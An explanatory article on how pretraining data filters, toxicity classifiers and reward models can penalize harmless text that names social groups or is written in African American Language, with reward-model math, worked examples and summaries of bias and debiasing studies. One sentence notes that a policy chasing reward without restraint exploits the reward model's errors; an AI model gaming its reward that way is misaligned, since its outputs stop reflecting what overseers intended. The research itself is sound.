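# How pretraining data filters affect reward models and the behavior of aligned language models

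## From filtered web text to a reward model: the steps and the possible routes of bias

Language models learn from web text, which developers filter before training. In a later stage called alignment, many developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Filters and reward models both sort text into better and worse, and both can mark down harmless text because it names a social group or uses a non-standard dialect. Researchers have mostly studied each link between the two separately, so claims about how far a filter's mistakes affect the reward model and the aligned model's behavior need care.

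*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reported that a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for rudeness, hate or abuse, rated the harmless sentence "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The word "gay" is an identity term, a word that names a social group, and it had appeared often in the abusive comments among the classifier's training examples. If a developer used such a classifier to filter web text, a page of advice for parents with many sentences like the first might never reach the language model. If a parent later asked the finished chatbot why a classmate has two fathers, a reward model might score a candidate answer that begins "Some people are gay" below an equally good one that avoids the word. Even if both things happened, that would not show that the filter caused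 the low score.

### The pipeline, step by step

The process starts with a crawl, a mass download of public web pages. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, describes the next steps in unusual detail. The developers started with existing collections of crawled text. They removed sites whose owners now bar AI crawlers, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and then filtered the remaining text.

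A data filter is any rule or classifier used to decide which text stays in the pretraining corpus. The crudest kind is a blocklist, which removes any document or sentence containing a listed word. Other filters use toxicity classifiers. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes removing toxic text as a common practice meant to lower the risk of harmful output. Quality classifiers score text by its similarity to a chosen reference set or by a rating such as educational value.

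The Apertus developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages. Most of their training examples were annotated on five scales, four of which concern groups (race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability), and they counted a text as toxic if its total was above zero. They then removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted scores. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) instead removed every document that scored above 0.5, or 4.14% of its corpus. A 5% cut removes one document in twenty however mild the worst documents are, while the share removed by a fixed cutoff depends on how the classifier spreads its scores. The Apertus team also did not run the toxicity filter on English collections that an educational-quality classifier had already selected. Filtering usually involves several filters, with different parts of the corpus passing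 through different ones.

Pretraining trains a model on the corpus to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model gives a probability to any continuation of any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning trains it to do so, using example prompts with good answers. The classic account of this and the later steps is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for which contractors had written demonstrations.

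The next step is to collect preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine responses at a time and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They then used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as a score. To build it, they started with an instruction-tuned model and removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities, so that they could train it to output a score instead. The starting model is called the reward model's base model, whether it is purely pretrained or instruction-tuned.

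In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 here, with no human labels). The reward model scores these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often.

The policy and the reward model may start from different base models, whose pretraining data may have been filtered differently. The Apertus developers, for example, did not build a reward model on Apertus. For prompts they judged uncontroversial, they used Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and tuned on 26 million preference pairs. The policy had therefore learned from text filtered by the Apertus developers, while the reward model's base had learned from text prepared by Meta. In such cases, anyone discussing the effects of filtering needs to specify which developer's filters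 they mean.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained an open model family with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning that includes rewards based on checkable answers. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) also used both methods, and added a stage that trains the smaller of their two models toward a published charter of principles. Pipelines like these have no separate reward model to inspect, but a penalty on identity terms may still be present in the preference pairs or in whatever model judged them.

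### How preference pairs become a score

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, then the chance that a judge prefers the chosen response $y^{+}$ to the rejected response $y^{-}$ is

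$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^{+})}}{e^{r(x,y^{+})}+e^{r(x,y^{-})}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the observed choice is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, so that the model ranks the rejected response higher, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. The gradient on the scores is then about 4.5 times as large. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on their difference.

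The loss does not include annotators' reasons for preferring one response over another. If they reject answers containing "gay" more often than chance, the reward model can reduce its loss by scoring such answers lower in general, even if the annotators were reacting to something else, such as rudeness that happened to accompany the word.

### Reward gap and spurious penalty

To find out whether a word costs an answer anything, researchers compare two texts with the same meaning that differ only in an identity term or in dialect. This is a counterfactual pair. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" form one in the looser sense usual in this work: the statement is of the same kind and only the group changes. For dialect, a pair might set "He be working late," in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans, against "He usually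 works late" in Standard American English (SAE), the variety treated as standard in US schools and media. The reward gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two members:

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{marked}}) - r(x, y_{\text{counterpart}}).$$

The "marked" version is the one that contains the identity term under study or is written in AAL. A negative gap means the marked version scores lower. Garg and colleagues averaged the absolute values of such differences for their classifiers. That average shows unequal treatment but doesn't show its direction, which is essential to a claim about penalties.

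On the Bradley-Terry reading, a gap of −1.5 would mean that the reward model predicts an 18% chance of a judge preferring the marked version. Gaps can be compared within one reward model, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, warn against comparing them across models, because each model's scores have their own scale. To compare models, they use measures that don't depend on the scale, such as how often a model scores one version above the other.

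A score gap alone does not establish a spurious penalty, which is a lower score caused by an identity term or dialect feature that does not make the text worse. A test must check both that the feature caused the lower score and that it did not make the text worse. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight." Only the first is a common insult, so a model should not score them equally. They call such pairs asymmetric, and they focused their analysis on comments that human raters had marked non-toxic, where asymmetry should be rarer. Similarly, if a user asks for a letter in formal standard English, an answer in AAL does not meet the request, which can explain a lower score without prejudice. The cleanest tests therefore use harmless content and prompts that do not call for a particular dialect.

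### From scores to the policy

Reward training does not simply make the policy produce the highest-scoring text. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, partly because a policy that chases the score without restraint will exploit the reward model's errors. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this compromise as

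$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that the aligned policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The term $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, which in practice is usually instruction-tuned. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. When $\beta$ is zero, the policy matches the starting model, and as $\beta$ grows, the reward has more influence on the policy. Dividing by $Z_x$, the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$ over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one.

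The formula solves a maximization problem. For each prompt, training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Substituting the definition of $\pi_r$ turns this expression into $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_x - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The policy has no influence on the left-hand term, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_r$.

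Many papers multiply the penalty by the constant instead. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) does this with $\beta$, so the exponent becomes $r/\beta$ and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model. The paper describes the formula as a kind of Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also notes that practical algorithms only approximate this objective, so the formula is a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect.

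In a simple example of a penalty, only two answers are possible, one with the word "gay" and one without. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the answer with the word gets a reward that is lower by 1. Its probability falls to 0.27 with $\beta = 1$ and to 0.12 with $\beta = 2$. If the starting model already leans away from the word and gives that answer a probability of 0.4, the same penalty with $\beta = 1$ lowers it to about 0.20.

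Filtering could therefore affect both $\pi_{\text{base}}$, by making some words less likely before any reward is involved, and $r$. If an aligned model rarely mentions gay people, that is weak evidence about its reward model, because the cause may be $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Checking the reward model for bias requires looking at the scores it assigns.

### Three routes from filter to reward

**Inherited weights.** Christian and colleagues point out that developers typically initialize reward models from language models. Filtering changes which sentences surround an identity term in the corpus, which could change the internal representation of the term that the model learns in pretraining. The reward model's scoring layer takes these representations as input, and preference training may leave part of the difference in place. The direction of the effect is hard to predict because a toxicity filter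 removes both harmless pages that mention gay people and pages that abuse them. The remaining contexts could be friendlier on balance or merely fewer.

To isolate the filter's effect, an experiment would pretrain two models on the same crawl with a single difference in filtering, build a reward model on each with identical preference data and settings, and compare how often each reward model gives low scores to the same harmless texts. If the results differed by more than they do between repeated runs with new random seeds, the filter would be the cause. Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full. Cost is one likely reason. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million. But they also released their data and smaller sample mixes, so outsiders could run a smaller version. Comparing reward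 models built on different companies' base models is much cheaper and can show that something passes from base to reward model, but those base models differ in far more than their filters.

**A reused classifier.** A developer who already has a toxicity classifier for filtering pretraining data may use it again in alignment: as part of the reward, to choose which responses count as rejected, or to decide which finished model is best. The labels used to train the classifier can also be reused. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) compares several detoxification methods, including a filter that drops training examples scored above 0.25 by the classifier Detoxify and, separately, a reward model made by tuning GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic text. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses 2,000 sentences from the Jigsaw toxicity data in experiments on reward models. Garg and colleagues also trained their classifiers on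 comments from a Jigsaw dataset. None of this shows that a commercial developer has used the same classifier for both pretraining filtering and alignment.

The clearest evidence that a filtering classifier was reused in alignment would be a training report that lists it at that stage. Where this is undocumented, the reward model's errors can help. Classifiers make odd, specific mistakes, so a reward model that penalized the same unexpected terms in the same order would be grounds to suspect reuse. An experiment can test this by keeping the base model fixed and replacing the classifier used in alignment. If the reward gap disappears, inherited weights were not enough to produce it. A reused classifier could also create the gap when the base model was trained on unfiltered text.

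**Shared human judgments.** A filter and a reward model may share a bias, even if neither influenced the other, because the people who labeled their training data made similar judgments. Some raters labeled comments for the toxicity classifier, and others compared chatbot answers for the reward model. If both groups tend to find a mention of gay people risky, or AAL careless, the classifier and the reward model will share that bias. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for their skill at spotting harmful output and had them note whether a response "denigrates a protected class." The same contractors made the rankings that trained the reward model, though the notes were separate from those rankings.

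A first test for this is to run a toxicity classifier over existing preference data, as *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) did with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Higher scores among rejected responses would show that annotators and the classifier tend to agree, but they might agree only on real abuse, as they should. A more informative test is whether annotators reject harmless responses that contain an identity term or are written in AAL more often than their counterparts without these features. Stronger evidence would come from having different people, including members of the groups concerned, judge the same pairs again. If a reward model trained from the same base on the new judgments no longer showed the gap, the original annotators' choices would be the better explanation.

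The routes can operate together, and a correlation between classifier scores and reward scores is consistent with any of them. To separate their effects, researchers have to change only the filter, the classifier used in alignment, or the annotators, and keep everything else the same.

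## Why toxicity classifiers flag identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers train on comments that people have labeled, and they learn to use anything that helps separate toxic comments from the rest. This includes insults and threats, but also harmless words that often appear near them. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) documented this for 51 identity terms. The researchers, at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, had trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had marked comments as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

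### The arithmetic of a word count

Those classifiers were neural networks, but a naive Bayes classifier makes the same mistake, and it is simple enough that the mistake is easy to see. It starts with the overall odds that a comment is toxic. For each word in the comment, it multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the word's frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in harmless ones. It ignores word order and context.

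In the test set that Dixon and colleagues held back, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, toxic comments containing "gay" made up 0.096 × 3% = 0.288% of all comments, which leaves 0.212% for harmless comments containing it. Harmless comments were 90.4% of the total, so

$$P(\text{gay} \mid \text{harmless}) = \frac{0.00212}{0.904} \approx 0.00235, \qquad \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{harmless})} = \frac{0.03}{0.00235} \approx 12.8.$$

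If the first three words of "Some people are gay" are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, only "gay" changes the odds that the sentence is toxic. The starting odds are 0.096/0.904, or about 0.106. Multiplying by 12.8 gives odds of 1.36, which is a probability of 0.58. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier flags the sentence.

The same calculation for other terms, using the frequencies that Dixon and colleagues published, gives this:

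| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Likelihood ratio | Score of a sentence otherwise neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 12.8 | 0.58 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 8.7 | 0.48 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 5.9 | 0.38 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.2 | 0.19 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.6 | 0.06 |

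The figures for rare words are unreliable because they rest on so few comments; only two or three toxic comments contain "heterosexual". The ratios for different words also multiply, so a neutral sentence containing both "gay" and "Muslim" would score about 0.75.

This classifier's association of "gay" with toxicity is accurate on average for these Talk pages, where 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic. It errs when it applies that average, taken from online arguments, to a sentence that attacks nobody or to a different kind of text. When Dixon and colleagues later collected passages from Wikipedia articles to use as harmless examples of identity terms, they checked 1,000 and found 99.5% non-toxic.

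A neural network can use context, so it could in principle learn that "gay" is harmless in some sentences and part of an insult in others. But by the figures above, the training set held only about 640 comments with the word, about 270 of them harmless. Dixon and colleagues argue that with too little data, the model did not have to learn the distinction. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which raised the toxicity scores of short neutral statements. Jigsaw slides published by Data Council list a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a one-line definition of a Muslim.

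### Dialect

A classifier can penalize a group's speech even when the text never names the group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday," which in African American Language (AAL) can simply mean "I saw him yesterday." Perspective API gave the AAL sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other sentence 6%.

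"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) examined two widely used collections of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 (Davidson et al., 2017) and one of about 100,000 (Founta et al., 2018). It estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from geolocated tweets and census data. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American Language (AAL) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

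They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless texts flagged}}{\text{all harmless texts}}.$$

The Davidson classifier misclassified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAL tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English, the estimator's category closest to SAE. For the "abusive" label in the Founta data, the corresponding rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The Davidson classifier was still more accurate on AAL (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators had labeled so many AAL tweets offensive that the classifier could match their labels by flagging most of them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, or even concluded that the classifier favored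 AAL.

These false positive rates may be underestimates because they are calculated only on tweets that annotators labeled inoffensive. If an annotator wrongly labeled a harmless AAL tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the tweet counts as a correct detection.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the pattern depended on the dataset. They trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections of tweets, then ran them on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAL and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in SAE, again classified with the Blodgett estimator. The training collections were the Davidson and Founta datasets, one by Waseem and Hovy, one by Waseem alone, and one by Golbeck and others. Because dialects differ in vocabulary, they repeated the comparison on only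 the tweets containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which African Americans typically use innocuously.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Label | AAL tweets flagged | SAE tweets flagged | Ratio | Ratio when both contain the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | the researchers | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| Waseem | activists | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| Davidson | crowdworkers | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 |
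| Golbeck | the researchers | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Founta | crowdworkers | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 |

The gap shrinks in every row when both groups of tweets contain the same word, and in the Davidson dataset most of it disappears. So vocabulary accounts for a good part of the dialect penalty. The rest could come from other vocabulary, from spelling and grammar, or from real differences in what the tweets said. Davidson and colleagues had no human labels for the tweets they tested on, and acknowledge that they cannot rule out the last explanation. The results for the label "hate speech" are less uniform. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson and Founta classifiers gave that label slightly less often to AAL tweets than to SAE tweets.

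### Skewed samples and annotators' judgments

Before training starts, the sample of text may be unrepresentative or the labels may be wrong. A skewed sample is enough to produce a biased classifier. Abuse is rare, so researchers often search for tweets containing words from a list instead of sampling at random. Suppose one tweet in ten is offensive in either dialect, but AAL tweets enter the dataset only through a search for swear words, which turns up 80 offensive tweets and 20 harmless ones. Any spelling typical of AAL then looks like strong evidence of offense, even though every label is correct. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) also makes the point that a skewed sample can bias a classifier even when the annotations are perfect.

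The compilers of the Davidson dataset searched Twitter for about 1,000 terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues explain that some terms associated with African American Language (AAL) were more frequent on Twitter than others on the list, so the search collected too much AAL. Annotators labeled 77% of the resulting tweets offensive, so the classifier's training data contained little ordinary conversation.

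In an experiment on labeling, Sap and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgments per tweet in each of three conditions. Workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. Those in the dialect condition also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and were told to treat it as a proxy for the author's race. Those in the race condition were told to consider the author's likely race. Workers said an AAL tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time in the control condition, 33.1% in the dialect condition and 30.1% in the race condition. They said the tweet offended them personally 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0% of the time, respectively, and for this question only the race condition differed significantly from the control.

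The text of the tweets stayed the same, so the differences came from what the workers knew or believed about the author. The lower figures are not necessarily correct. Sap and colleagues note that people who want to avoid seeming prejudiced may answer differently, and about three quarters of their workers were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also reinforce annotators' biases. Still, the experiment shows that annotators label AAL tweets "offensive" more often when they see them without context, as is usual, than when they know something about the speaker. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' own attitudes also affect their labels. Choosing annotators for their expertise does not guarantee unbiased labels either. Activists against racism and sexism labeled the Waseem dataset, and the classifier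 trained on it still flagged AAL tweets as sexist twice as often.

The sample seems to be the main problem for identity terms, since a rater who marks an insult containing "gay" as toxic has labeled it correctly. For dialect, both the sample and rater error contribute to the gap, and these studies do not measure how much of it each explains.

### What changed in Perspective API

A false positive rate depends on the cutoff, and users of toxicity scores choose different cutoffs or use the raw scores to rank text. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore built their measures on the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5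 means chance. They compute it in three ways for each group:

- Subgroup AUC takes both comments from those that mention the group. A low value means the classifier cannot tell abuse from harmless talk about that group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the rest of the data with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means harmless mentions often outscore real abuse, which leads to false positives.
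- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the rest of the data with toxic ones that mention the group. A low value means the classifier is likely to miss abuse.

They applied these measures to two versions of the Perspective model, the original TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless text about some groups. The first test used 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting 50 identity terms into toxic and harmless templates. The BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The 0.43 means the original model scored a harmless sentence with "homosexual" above a toxic sentence without the word more often than not.

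The subgroup AUC for "gay," by contrast, was already 0.98 in the original version. Among sentences containing the word, the model almost always scored hostile ones above neutral ones, but it scored all of them too high. The word-count classifier would do the same, because it multiplies the toxicity odds of every sentence containing "gay" by 12.8, which raises their scores without changing their order.

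The retraining did not remove this upward shift. Borkan and colleagues also compare harmless sentences with each other, using the negative average equality gap. This measure is one half minus the probability that a harmless sentence from the rest of the data scores higher than a harmless one that mentions the group, so zero is ideal and 0.5 is the maximum. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, which means that after retraining a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time. The retraining would therefore greatly improve results for someone who applies a suitable cutoff, but would make almost no difference to someone who ranks harmless texts by score.

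Results were less favorable on real comments than on the templates. Borkan and colleagues tested both versions on comments from online forums, including 450,000 that raters had labeled with the identities mentioned. About 28% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. TOXICITY@6 did better than TOXICITY@1 for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated the added text, but results changed little across comments of all lengths. Results for short comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text about those groups.

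Later changes to Perspective were harder to follow. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Jigsaw for retraining the model without letting users keep a fixed version. It cites a 2023 test that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test language models. With the newer model, about 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A bias figure for Perspective therefore applies only to the version in use on the day of the test.

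### Debiasing and its limits

If "gay" scores too high because the training data lack harmless examples, adding some should help. By the arithmetic above, the Wikipedia training set would need about 3,200 more harmless comments containing "gay" to bring the toxic share of such comments down to the 9.6% average. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, spread over the worst-affected terms and matched to comments of different lengths. As a control, they trained other models with the same number of random passages. They then added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, while performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. This is good evidence that the skewed sample was a cause, although most of the variation between terms remained.

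Rebalancing the training data can also increase false positives. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) trained classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity terms. For their logistic regression model, this raised the false positive rate from 3% to 10% on comments with identity terms, and from 1% to 6% on other comments. The classifier became fairer by the ratio of the two rates, which fell from three to less than two, but it flagged over three times as many harmless comments with identity terms. This probably happened because toxic comments went from 8% of the training data to half of it, which made the model more likely to label any comment toxic.

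Bias against dialect has proved harder to correct. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of automatic correction on a classifier trained on the Founta dataset. Before correction, the classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAL tweets. One method trains a second, deliberately biased model on only the dialect estimate, so that the main model relies less on dialect. This lowered the rate to 16.1%. The other discards training examples that are suspiciously easy to classify. Its best version kept only the hardest third of the data and lowered the rate to 13.7%.

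They then changed the labels instead of the training method. GPT-3 rewrote AAL tweets in white-aligned English, and if a classifier judged the rewrite of a tweet labeled toxic to be harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels and lowered the false positive rate to 12.7%, the best result. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, the original classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. Relabeling narrowed the gap to 10.6% and 6.9%. Training on only the hardest examples lowered both rates but slightly increased the ratio between them.

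Relabeling worked best, which fits the view that some of the labels were wrong, but it fell well short of removing the bias. The procedure was also crude. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84%. They advise against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data had probably been selected in a way that gave it little exposure to AAL. They also point out that the test data contain the same biased labels, so a fairer classifier can be marked wrong for correct predictions.

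Other researchers have tried to hide dialect or identity terms from the classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* used adversarial training, which penalizes a model for encoding dialect, but Zhou and colleagues describe the gains in fairness as small. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) object in *SS-BERT* that hiding identity terms discards useful information, because a group's name is often part of what makes a comment insulting. Their model keeps the terms and adds an estimate of how opinionated the comment is. It made fewer false positives than a standard classifier, such as flagging the plain statement "men and women are segregated in mosques."

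### Classifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments are old, but some of the models are still available. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on Jigsaw data, on 10,000 tweets in AAL and 10,000 in SAE. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAL and 0.15 for SAE, and the average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005. Ghimire did not match the tweets for content and assumed that all of them were harmless, so the gap may partly reflect what people were writing about. In an example closer to a controlled test, the model scored "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.90 and the same sentence about a "Christian guy" at 0.68.

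Toxic-bert is an older model, and its makers now recommend Detoxify, which Ghimire did not test. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's data and that its makers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. Some newer moderators, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that take a written policy as input along with the text. A developer can state in the policy that neutral mentions of a group are acceptable, but the outcome depends on how well the policy is written and how the model applies it. A model applying a rule against profanity could still flag "I saw his ass yesterday." *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a critique of automated moderation, still relies on the 2019 Twitter studies to argue that moderation penalizes AAL.

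Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective API. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines. Without these, outsiders can measure how much more often Perspective flagged AAL, but they cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the text they were given caused the difference.

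## What filters remove from the training text

When a developer filters text by toxicity score, each false positive removes a non-toxic page from the training data. But toxicity filters usually remove little, around 4 or 5% of documents in the two pipelines described earlier. Word lists and quality classifiers can remove far more, and they make different mistakes. Five audits have examined what text filters remove and who wrote it. Their findings conflict in places, partly because they tested different filters and partly because it is hard to tell who wrote a web page.

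### How each kind of filter decides

The best-known blocklist was used to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from an April 2019 web crawl and used to train the T5 language models. Their script dropped every document that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex". Omitting that word from search suggestions does little harm, but dropping every document that contains it removes sex education leaflets along with pornography.

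A one-word rule is also more likely to remove long documents. In the versions of C4 that Dodge and colleagues published, the list removes 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. If listed words made up one word in 10,000 and were scattered at random, a 430-word document would have a 4% chance of containing one, and a 1,400-word document a 13% chance.

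Some blocklists work on web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that skips 4.6 million listed domains and scores addresses by the words in them, weighted by severity. The pipeline does both before extracting any text from the page.

A toxicity classifier replaces the list with a score and a cutoff, so a page that contains a rude word can still survive.

Quality classifiers measure resemblance to text that the developer has chosen as good. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. They took 240 million tokens of reference text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They set this against 240 million tokens of ordinary web crawl. A logistic regression then learned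 to tell the two apart from single words and pairs of neighboring words:

$$P(\text{high quality} \mid d) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j\, x_j(d)\Big).$$

Here $x_j(d)$ measures how often the word or pair $j$ occurs in document $d$. The weight $w_j$ is positive if $j$ is more typical of the reference text and negative if it is more typical of the crawl. The constant $b$ sets the starting level, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's training loss. The rebuilt classifier sorted 91.7% of new text correctly. But nobody had labeled the text as well or badly written, so the score reflects a document's subject and its resemblance to an encyclopedia or a newspaper as well as the quality of its prose. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) note in *AboutMe* that GPT-3's developers sampled documents according to their scores. A low score therefore made a page unlikely to enter the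 corpus but did not rule it out.

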